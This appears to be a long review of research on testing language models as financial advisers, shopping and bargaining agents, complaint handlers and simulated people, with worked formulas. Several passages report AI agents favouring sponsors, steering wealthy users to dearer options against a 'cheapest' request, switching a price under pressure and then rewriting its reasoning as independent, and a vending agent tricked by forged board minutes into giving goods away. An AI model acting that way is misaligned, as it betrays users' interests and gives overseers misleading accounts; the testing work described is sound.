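The advice was weaker on adjustments. GPT-5.2 favoured round numbers for saving and fixed rules for retirement withdrawals. Retired people spent too little of their savings, and people who lost their jobs cut their spending sharply even when they had enough money to avoid it.

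The model also let portfolios drift. If a client holds £60,000 in stocks and £40,000 in bonds and the stocks gain 30%, her share in stocks rises from 60% to 66%. She would have to move £7,200 into bonds to return to 60%, but the advice seldom led to such trades. Missing information can't fully explain this, because a structured prompt that listed all the person's finances and asked for professional life-cycle planning improved the spending advice but didn't increase rebalancing. A tester can check for drift by giving the model the client's target along with holdings that have moved away from it.

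Requests written by men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than those written by women, mainly because the model recommended more stocks. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended diversified stocks came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label. A fairness test that changes only the label would therefore miss most of the gap.

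Race labels made essentially no difference to GPT-5.2's advice. But Prof G Media reports a test of seven chatbots in which several recommended a larger emergency fund for the same household when its head was a Black man.

### What the portfolios contain

A suitable share in stocks can still consist of poorly chosen ones. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 and early versions of Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. None was a reasoning model. They varied the investor's age and appetite for risk, sent 270 prompts in their basic design, and compared the portfolios with a fund that tracks stock markets worldwide. The recommended portfolios were riskier in five ways:

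- They held more US stocks.
- They concentrated on fewer industries.
- They followed recent trends more closely.
- They put more into actively managed investments.
- They had higher costs.

Prompts designed to correct these biases only partly worked.

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, found similar faults when they collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs. The portfolios were undiversified and favoured large companies whose share prices had been rising. The models mainly chose companies getting the most media attention. The portfolios didn't earn significantly more than comparable investments.

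Differences in what was requested may explain part of these results. Winder and colleagues asked for names and ticker symbols, and Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks, whereas the respondents in the lifetime simulation asked more general questions and mostly got diversified funds. Testers should include both kinds of request, since real clients will make both.

Whether the advice helps also depends on what the client would have done without it. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied the trading records of American investors whose wealth management platform had introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Adopters shifted their investment from individual stocks towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points. On average, this recovered 0.43 percentage points of the expected return they had been losing through poor diversification, and 1.01 points for those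 with the least diversified portfolios. So a model can improve a client's portfolio even if the one it recommends is worse than a world index fund.

Baldinger compared investors who adopted the assistant at different times. The investors chose when to start, and some may have started because they already planned to diversify.

### Whether advice changes behaviour

A randomised trial removes that uncertainty. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups in July 2026. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation, one talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, one did both, and one did neither.

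This design shows whether the conversation changes how people act on their expectations. Suppose the inflation figure raises planned spending by $30 a month among people who don't talk to the assistant, but lowers it by $10 among those who do. The conversation has lowered the response by $40. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that talking to the assistant changed how expectations affected both planned and actual spending. The assistant generally recommended spending less. But the conversation left people's uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

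Higher expected inflation can be a reason to spend more now or to spend less. If interest rates stay the same, savings will buy less later, which is a reason to replace an old car now. But a household whose wages lag behind prices may still need to cut back. A tester can vary whether the client's wages keep up with inflation and check whether the model's advice changes.

Other decisions may be harder to influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

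### Human advisers and simple rules

A model's faults matter less if human advisers are no better. Choukhmane and colleagues cite evidence that professional advisers are often expensive, have conflicts of interest, and give low-quality advice that differs by gender. Bakshi and colleagues cite research by Rumpf and colleagues, who found that an LLM's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as the advice of professionals and laypeople. But Bakshi and colleagues also cite evidence that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different needs. Human advice may therefore vary less partly because it takes less account of the client.

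Simple rules are another alternative, and they can do well because Merton's formula depends on the expected return on stocks, which is hard to estimate. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, even 100 years of data leave a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the estimated advantage of stocks over the safe account is 5 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9. For the client with a $\gamma$ of 2.5, the best share in stocks could then be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

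Small errors in the share cost little, however. The loss from holding $w$ instead of the best share is

$$V(w^*) - V(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2 (w - w^*)^2$$

For this client, a share in stocks that is 10 points from the best one costs the equivalent of £50 a year on £100,000, and one that is 30 points away costs £450. An adviser who calculates the share from 100 years of data will typically be about 20 points off, at an average cost of £200. A fixed rule of 50% in stocks does better than that if the best share is between 30% and 70%. It also does better than an adviser who starts from the right share but moves it by 33.5 points because the client ticked the wrong box, an error that would cost about £560.

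The same rule would be very bad for some clients. Someone with a $\gamma$ of 10 should hold 12.5% in stocks, and holding 50% would cost her the equivalent of about £2,800 a year. A better rule would use several questions to sort clients into a few broad risk groups, and adjust for age and existing holdings. The tester can apply this rule and the model to the same clients and compare the losses under a range of assumptions about returns. A model that can't beat the rule adds little to the choice of portfolio, though it may still help by explaining the choice.

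Simple rules are less reliable for spending, where the right answer can change suddenly. "Save 15% of your income" is reasonable advice for someone in steady work, but not for a client who has just lost her job and has a year's expenses in the bank. The test set should include clients like her.

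## Testing models that serve customers, buy and negotiate

Unlike a model that recommends a portfolio, which gives one answer based on facts in the prompt, a model that buys, sells or settles complaints acts over several steps. It has to find information, sometimes at a cost, and deal with people who want something from it. These tasks are harder to control in a test, but the tester can often score the result in money.

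A bad result can have several causes. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest suitable printer but buys a more expensive one.

| Fault | What went wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | It gave extra weight to a well-known brand | Swap the brand names |
| Attention | It never opened the cheaper printer's page | Put all the details in the prompt |
| Competence | It read the page but added up the delivery charges wrongly | Set the sum as a separate question |
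| Loyalty | It favoured a sponsor or gave in to a salesperson | Remove the sponsor or the pressure |

### A shop with a known best purchase

To know which purchase is best, the tester has to fix what each product is worth to the principal. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) does this with a formula for the utility of product $a$:

$$U(a) = \sum_j \theta_j \frac{v_{aj}}{10} - \frac{p_a - p_{\min}}{400}$$

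Here $v_{aj}$ is the product's score out of 10 on attribute $j$, $\theta_j$ is the weight the user gives that attribute, $p_a$ is the price and $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest product. Buying nothing has a utility of 0.24, so an agent should buy nothing if every product has a lower utility.

Results in pounds are easier to interpret. Let $w(a)$ be what a product is worth to the principal minus its price, with $w = 0$ for buying nothing. If the agent reads about the products in set $S$, makes $n$ inspections that cost $c$ each, and then picks $a$ from $S$, it falls short of a fully informed buyer by

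$$L = \Big(\max_{\text{all}} w - \max_{S} w\Big) + \Big(\max_{S} w - w(a)\Big) + nc$$

Suppose three printers would leave an office £80, £60 and £30 better off. The office's agent pays £2 each to inspect the second and third, then buys the third. The office loses £20 because the agent never looked at the best printer, £30 because it chose the worse of the two it inspected, and £4 in fees. The £20 loss suggests a problem with the agent's attention, and the £30 loss suggests one with its preferences, competence or loyalty.

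Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because information can cost more than it saves. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes the right rule, which is to stop buying information when the next piece is worth less than its price. If checking the weight of a rival bag of coffee has a 50% chance of revealing a saving of £3 a bag, the check is worth £1.50 to someone buying one bag and £150 to someone buying 100.

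For each run, the tester should record:

- the product, the price paid and the shortfall
- which details the agent read, in what order and at what cost
- the questions it asked the user
- any breach of a firm limit, such as the budget
- whether it completed the purchase

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, assistants and sellers. Assistants saved their users about $13 a day at first and about $9 once sellers had adjusted their prices and fees. A test shop whose sellers never react will therefore overstate how much an agent saves. About 43% of the remaining saving came from securing cars that the renters would otherwise have failed to book, so an agent's ability to complete a purchase matters more than it may seem.

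The tester can then change one condition at a time. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) starts with a purchase that has everything in its favour, then makes it non-returnable, puts it 20% over budget, removes the evidence about a feature or adds a low-stock warning. It also includes two offers priced at only 12% of the budget, one explained by a clearance sale and the other unexplained and from an unrated seller. A careful agent should treat these two offers differently. Testers don't have to build a shop, since MIT Media Lab's software can alter the prices and ratings an agent sees on an existing website.

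### Missed bargains

Some models fail to choose the best product even in a simple shop. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed models a page of eight products and told them to explain their reasoning before choosing. In one test, the products were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%, while a random choice would miss it 87.5% of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in none.

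The models made fewer errors when the differences were larger, which suggests that they overlooked small differences. Missing a 1% discount on a £20 item costs only 20p, so the tester should report the money lost as well as the failure rate. A product's position on the page could cost the buyer more. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strong position effects remained when the models received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page, so misreading the picture was not the cause.

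Agents can also fail to look for the information they need. In *Shopping by algorithm* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma had eight models buy coffee in a simulated shop where each detail required a separate request. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the results without naming the models. When the goal was vague and requests were free, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per weight in 89% of sessions. Charging $10 per request reduced this to 29%, and the models often didn't request the package weight. When the prompt asked for the lowest price per weight, they chose it in 94% of sessions with free requests and 83% with the charge.

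The models could evidently do the calculation, and those that skipped the inspection may not have been inattentive. Few shoppers could save $10 on a bag of coffee, so an agent spending its user's money might be right to skip the inspection, and the agents that kept paying under the specific goal might have been wasting money. A tester who charges for information should make some orders large enough to justify the cost and others too small, then check whether the agent inspects more often when the order is large.

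In ordinary shopping, only the user knows much of the information the agent is missing. Visa tested 22 agents by sending them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Another AI agent played the shopper. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, but volunteered only some of them. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, built on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 76% for a Claude agent and 64% for an OpenAI agent. Each agent made only 15 trips, so chance could explain the gap between 82% and 76%.

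Some agents bought the wrong product and others suggested nothing suitable. To find out how many failed because they didn't ask, a tester can repeat the trips with the shopper's full list in the first message. Any remaining failures come from the search or the choice.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested whether shopping agents avoid suspicious bargains. Nine models made 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Only Claude Opus never did. The records of what each agent read are useful because the overall rate doesn't show whether the other agents missed the warning signs or saw them and bought anyway.

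### Putting a price on a sales pitch

Nudges move shopping agents, but acceptance rates don't show how much money is at stake. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this by adding a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched products and raising that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of choices the product wins when it costs a fraction $g$ more than its rival, the sentence is worth

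$$PE = \inf\{g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

Suppose that when a pair of £100 headphones has the sentence, the model chooses it 70% of the time at a premium of 8% and 40% of the time at 12%. A straight line between these two points reaches 50% at a premium of about 10.7%, so the sentence can cost the user up to about £10.70.

Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The models answered with a single word and no written reasoning. When prices were equal, six of the sales pitches each won at least 95% of choices, so they looked equally strong. But their effects were equivalent to price differences ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%.

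A high premium can be reasonable, because a line such as "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be real evidence of quality. But one of the largest premiums came from saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, when its rival's description said that 1 out of 10 returns it. Both descriptions state the same fact, so the user got nothing for the extra money.

### Dearer options for wealthier users

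A personal agent with access to its user's email and finances can use that information for or against her. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments on agents built from 13 models, all from families with a reasoning mode. Each agent picked five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes. The 32 invented users made identical requests, such as help getting to a meeting in Chicago, but differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

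The price gap was the average price recommended to users with high net worth minus the average for users in financial trouble. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users in every area with usable results. The table shows some of the gaps.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
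| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | not usable |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

These gaps alone don't prove that an agent is disloyal to its user. A wealthy traveller may well prefer a more comfortable flight, and Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off. An agent that infers her preferences from her bank balance has, at worst, guessed them poorly.

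The evidence is stronger when the user asks for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. An inability to find cheaper flights can't explain this, since the same model found them for other users who made the same request. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20. These figures average five recommendations, so even an agent that followed the request faithfully would have averaged more than the cheapest fare of $91. The models rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed other factors against cost.

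Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models may have taken "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with the user's means. A numerical price limit is harder to interpret that way, and it nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester should therefore try both a verbal instruction and a numerical limit.

Withholding information narrowed the gaps only when the right details were withheld. Blocking financial details reduced the capable models' flight gaps to about $20 or less, but blocking employment details increased Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap from $284 to $317. Agents also inferred wealth from email. Opus's flight gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open the whole inbox, perhaps because it opened the financial emails first and the other messages then weakened their effect.

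A sponsor creates a more direct conflict of interest. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on tasks such as booking flights, and 15 recommended expensive sponsored options over cheaper alternatives, according to Landes's *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers*. An agent can also steer a purchase earlier, through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation* includes an agent instructed to ask users about the sponsored product's strongest feature but not about its rival's. The user answers honestly, and a separate model with no information about the sponsor makes the choice. Testing only that model would miss the cause, so testers should compare purchases made after sponsored questions with those made after neutral ones.

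### Refunds and complaints

There is little direct evidence on customer support. Most tests check whether a model knows the product or follows a procedure. No published experiment appears to have checked whether a support model gives equal refunds to different customers with the same complaint.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,500 scenarios built from real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. A simulated customer starts with a partial complaint and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. Another model rates the agent's manner, its handling of the process and the fairness of the outcome, each from 1 to 5. The experimenters also record "goodwill", the discretionary sum the agent offers.

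Many agents offered money before they knew what had happened. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant facts. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. Qwen offered 40% more than DeepSeek overall but received lower ratings.

Most of the models offered more for serious complaints than for minor ones, so they could tell the difference. They also handled complaints much better when they received all the facts at the start. Both findings suggest that the models' main weakness is gathering information. Written procedures also helped, raising GPT-5's average rating from 3.45 to 3.92. Asking models to criticise and revise their own replies lowered their ratings.

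Ng and colleagues found that LLM agents were too passive with quiet customers and conceded too much to aggressive ones. But the scenarios didn't include full company policies, and the study had no human agents for comparison, so we can't tell from the results whether any particular offer was too high.

A company can fill this gap with its own policy. Suppose the policy allows £40 for a late delivery. The tester writes a calm version and an angry version of one complaint, with the same facts, and runs each many times. If the calm customer gets £40 on average and the angry one gets £55, anger raises the average payout by £15. With 10,000 such complaints a year, a fifth of them angry, the company overpays by £30,000 and treats its polite customers unfairly. The same test can measure the effect of a customer's name, written dialect or threat to complain on social media.

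Agents that remember earlier cases need an additional test. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists errors that memory could cause. An agent that has refunded several lost parcels might refund a customer who signed for the delivery, and one that has read about refund fraud might refuse refunds to everyone who returns many items. The tester should run cases like these both in a new session and after a series of misleading cases.

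In the best-known field case, Anthropic put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists could message it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they twice persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which it gave away, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

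In the first episode, the agent put its customers' wishes ahead of its owner's interests, which is a failure of loyalty. In the second, it may have been trying to obey its owner but failed to check a document, which is a failure of competence. A tester can separate these faults by presenting a forged order with and without a way to verify it, then seeing whether the agent never uses the check or finds that the order is false and obeys anyway. The journalists were trying to break the shop, so the losses are weak evidence of how the agent would handle ordinary customers.

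### Price recommendations

Pressure can also come from the principal's own staff. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef) collected 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, two small models that can reason before answering. Each model was given a description of a product that cost $12 to make and a price suggested by an intern, a manager or a consulting firm. The suggestions ranged from $10, which would lose money on every sale, to $160, which was equally indefensible.

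When the suggestion came before the model's own recommendation, both models gave it less weight as it became less plausible. Claude also gave more weight to more credible sources, which is reasonable if a consulting firm knows more than an intern. But after Claude had recommended a price, asking "Are you sure?" once and repeating the suggestion often made it switch. It then rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its recommendations more cautiously.

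Repeating a suggestion adds no evidence, so an independent adviser should hardly move. A tester can measure the movement as

$$m = \frac{\text{final price} - \text{first price}}{\text{suggested price} - \text{first price}}$$

If a model first recommends £60, then recommends £90 after a suggestion of £100, $m$ is 0.75. The average can mislead. Under repeated challenges suggesting plausible but distant prices, Claude's answers split into one group at the suggested price and another near its original recommendation, so an average of 0.5 would describe almost none of them.

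Claude resisted very low prices better than very high ones. In the conversations that remained unresolved, after repeated challenges, it held out against $10 in 87% of cases but against $160 in only 19%. Making the product description vaguer or removing the cost information had little effect on the overall results. Claude usually rejected absurd prices before anyone challenged it, so it seems to have given in because it deferred to the user, not because it couldn't judge prices.

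### Bargaining

A natural way to score a negotiation is by how much each side gains. In the main game in *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), an item is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and neither knows the other's figure. A sale at 55 earns the seller 15 and the buyer 5. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

Six models, including the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro and the non-reasoning GPT-4o, played each role, buyer and seller, 120 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer, so a company that tests a model only as a seller can't assume the model will buy well. A test against one opponent also may not predict results against another.

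First offers predicted final prices when models played against copies of themselves, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but an opening price also limits what the seller can get, since a buyer rarely offers more than the asking price. A cleaner test would assign the opening offer at random and keep everything else the same. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to this by instructing sellers to use anchoring. The tactic influenced the models, but it had less effect on those that reasoned.

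Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with very different costs often opened at the same round price, such as 50. A simple benchmark shows why this is a problem. If a seller with cost $c$ can make only one offer and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the expected profit from asking $P$ is

$$\frac{(P - c)(100 - P)}{100}$$

This is highest at $P = (100 + c)/2$, so a seller with a cost of 20 should ask 60 and one with a cost of 40 should ask 70. Bargaining over several rounds is more complicated, but a seller that ignores its own costs will still tend to misprice. A tester can check for this by changing only the cost and seeing whether the opening price moves.

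### Strategic games

Some decisions depend on predicting other people's choices. In the "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average. If the fraction is one-half and everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 25. If everyone else works that out and picks 25, the best choice falls to about 12 or 13, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0.

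*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues gave 16 versions of such games to Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the one-half version, people picked about 27 on average, Claude 12.72 and Llama 2.00. The models seemed to reason more steps ahead than people do.

A model that takes more steps of reasoning doesn't always do better. If a large group of people averages 27, the target is 13.5, and Claude's typical number would beat Llama's. Llama's would be closer to the target only if the group averaged less than about 15. A tester should therefore score a model on how it does against the kind of opponents it will meet, not on how close it comes to the theoretical solution.

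With two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, a player doesn't need to predict the other's choice. The target is always below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number wins and choosing 0 can never lose. This makes 0 a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other choice whatever the opponent does. The models picked low numbers, but none of them gave this argument in their written explanations. This gap in competence could cost money in a game where guessing what others will do leads a model away from the dominant choice.

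A purchasing model can be tested this way in a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If a machine is worth £1,000 to the company, bidding £1,000 is weakly dominant, meaning that no other bid can do better, whatever rivals bid. A model that bids £900 to get a lower price pays the same when it wins as it would have paid with a bid of £1,000. If the highest rival bid is £950, it loses the auction and misses a £50 gain.

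## Testing models used in policy analysis

An official comparing two housing subsidies may ask a model which one to adopt, or how many households would apply for each. The recommendation depends on how the model weighs one group's gains against another's losses, while the forecast depends on how well it predicts what real people do, including their mistakes. A model can do one of these jobs well and the other badly, so an analyst should test them separately.

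### How a model weighs unequal gains

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. If a person receives $x$ and someone else receives $y$, her utility is

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - \beta \max(x - y, 0)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight she puts on being behind and $\beta$ the weight on being ahead. Both are zero for someone who cares only about her own money.

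Suppose she divides £10 and gives away $g$. Up to £5, she stays ahead by $10 - 2g$, so

$$U = 10 - g - \beta(10 - 2g) = 10(1 - \beta) + (2\beta - 1)g$$

If $\beta$ is more than one half, every pound she gives raises her utility until the shares are equal. Each pound beyond that puts her behind and lowers her utility by $1 + 2\alpha$, so she splits the money equally. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4 to her and an equal split is worth 5. With a $\beta$ of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so she gives nothing.

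In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models, including two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, to make a similar decision. The other player could refuse the offer, but the model would then keep the whole pot, so a selfish player would offer nothing. Most models usually offered about half the pot, whatever its size. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

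Cook and colleagues estimate that most of the models dislike unequal splits more than people do in similar experiments. For all models except Gemma and Maverick, the estimated weight on being ahead ranges from about 1.5 to 3.7. The human averages they cite are about 0.4 and 0.5 for the two weights. The direction of this result is more reliable than the size, because the formula also has a noise parameter. Weights of 1.5 on being ahead and 1 on being behind, with noise of 0.3, predict exactly the same offers as weights of 2.5 and 2.5 with noise of 0.6. The offers can therefore show that a model's weight on being ahead exceeds one half, but not by how much.

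Mistral Small 3.1, a non-reasoning model, offered about 44% of the pot when it played a character called Player A, but about 1% when it advised Player A. Officials mostly use models as advisers, so a model's generosity as a player may be a poor guide to its advice. Advising Player A is also an imperfect test of policy advice, because an adviser to one player has a reason to favour that player, whereas an official has to consider everyone the policy affects.

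Cook and colleagues also presented the game as a currency trade, in which a trader chooses what discount to offer a buyer. Offering no discount is still best for the trader. The models' choices moved closer to zero, and both Llama 4 models always chose it. Part of the reason seems to be that the new setting no longer led the models to draw on published research on sharing games. The change isn't necessarily inconsistent, since people also share less with a distant trading partner. Still, a model whose choices seem fair when a prompt mentions sharing may disregard fairness when the same transfer appears as a price or a tax rate.

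Tests that ask a model to divide a fixed sum leave out a common policy problem, because in practice a more equal division can reduce the total. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave models choices involving this trade-off. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model, tended to choose the option with the larger total.

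An analyst can measure how a model trades off equality against total payments. Suppose design A pays £100 to each of two equally large groups, and design B pays £80 to one and a larger sum to the other. She raises the larger sum until the model switches to B. If it switches at £160, B pays £40 more in total but leaves a gap of £80 between the groups, so the model's choice implies that each pound of inequality costs 50p. She can then compare that figure with the weight her department uses.

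### Patience and the current budget

Policies also trade present costs against future benefits. Cook and colleagues measured patience with a job-search problem in which an unemployed worker receives a wage offer every day. She can accept the offer and earn that wage for life, or stay on unemployment benefit and wait for another. The discount factor $d$ is the value today of £1 tomorrow.

Suppose the benefit is £50 a day and each offer is equally likely to be £100 or £200. Accepting £100 is worth $100/(1-d)$. If she refuses it and holds out for £200, the value $V$ of waiting satisfies

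$$V = 50 + d\left(\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{200}{1-d} + \frac{1}{2}V\right)$$

The two are equal when $d$ is 0.5, so a more patient worker should refuse £100.

The models' average daily discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even a model with a factor of 0.8 is very impatient, because it values £100 in a week at only £21 today. Reusens and colleagues cite earlier research that also found models discounting the future more than people do. The estimates also varied widely within each model, so an analyst should state the discount rate in the prompt rather than leave it to the model. The larger models followed a clear minimum wage more often than the smallest, and the reasoning versions of Phi 4 were less consistent than the ordinary one.

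Models can also favour whatever policy is already in place. Horton and colleagues asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and presented each of four possible splits in turn as the current one. Presenting a split as current multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. Some caution about change is sensible if reorganising a budget is costly, but the prompt included no such cost.

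### Simulated people

Horton and colleagues propose using language models as simulated people, which they call *Homo silicus*. Economists have long worked out what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational person, would do in a given situation. A researcher can instead give a language model some money, information and preferences, describe the situation and record its choice. Horton and colleagues recommend this mainly for exploring ideas and piloting experiments, and say the results still need to be confirmed with real people.

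One experiment used a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 always did so when told to hold left-wing views, and was more tolerant when told to be conservative or libertarian. It also generally judged larger increases more harshly. None of the ten versions of the question written to reverse the political pattern did so.

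In another experiment, 43 models chose which of two applicants to hire as a dishwasher. A minimum wage of $15 led them to hire workers with one to three more months of experience on average, and a field experiment found an effect in the same direction. But because the prompt required the models to hire someone, the experiment couldn't show whether a minimum wage reduces employment, which is often what officials most want to know.

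Without further instructions, the models' choices matched people's poorly in games about dividing money. Horton and colleagues improved the match by mixing simulated players of three types, which cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff. For GPT-4o, the mix that best fitted human choices was 10% fair, 37% efficient and 53% selfish. The researchers then used each model's mix to predict behaviour in more complicated games. The average squared error across four models fell by almost half, from 0.182 to 0.094, but the remaining error still corresponds to a typical error of about 31 percentage points in the share of people choosing an option.

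Personas based on measured traits seem to help more than those based on life stories. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 coins and both get nothing if the other refuses. Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins, whereas people often reject low offers.

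Kitadai and colleagues then created 1,000 personas from real people's scores on up to 21 measures, such as altruism and patience. With all 21, the gap between GPT-4o's responses and people's fell by about two-thirds. Gemini did better with six measures than with 21. The personas improved the proposers' offers much less, perhaps because proposers also have to predict what the other player will accept. By contrast, detailed fictional biographies explained less than 6% of the variation in offers for every model that Cook and colleagues tested with them except Gemma 3.

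### Expecting people to be too rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff. For people's actual choices, the correlation was only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys came closer to human choices than its predictions for humans did. Without this reasoning, its predictions were noisier and matched people's choices less well.

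An analyst may not notice when a model overestimates how rationally people act, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what a person wanted from what she chose, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. A simulated household's reasons can therefore sound convincing even when its behaviour doesn't match that of real households.

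Evidence from later models is mixed:

- In the beauty contest games with Claude Sonnet 4 and other models, the models expected too much logic from both first-year students and experienced scientists, according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. But Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found LLM agents that reasoned fewer steps ahead than people in the same kind of game.
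- *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found simulated participants more rational than people on average in business experiments. There were exceptions. When conditions were changing quickly, the best forecasters would have moved 94% of the way towards the latest figure. People moved 89% of the way, and the models moved less than that.
- In simulations of attitudes to online security and privacy, GPT-5's extended reasoning did not improve the match with people, according to *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026).

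Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested twelve models on choices between standard and premium products. Like people, the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning, chose the premium product more often when the prompt described the purchase as a treat. In theory, people do this because thinking of a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes, in an analysis that excluded GPT-5.4 and Gemini because their scores were unavailable. A model's choices can therefore shift in the same direction as people's while its response to prices is wrong, which matters if the model is used to analyze a subsidy.

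A more favourable result comes from a study by Omar Abdel Haq and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026). GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans chose which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

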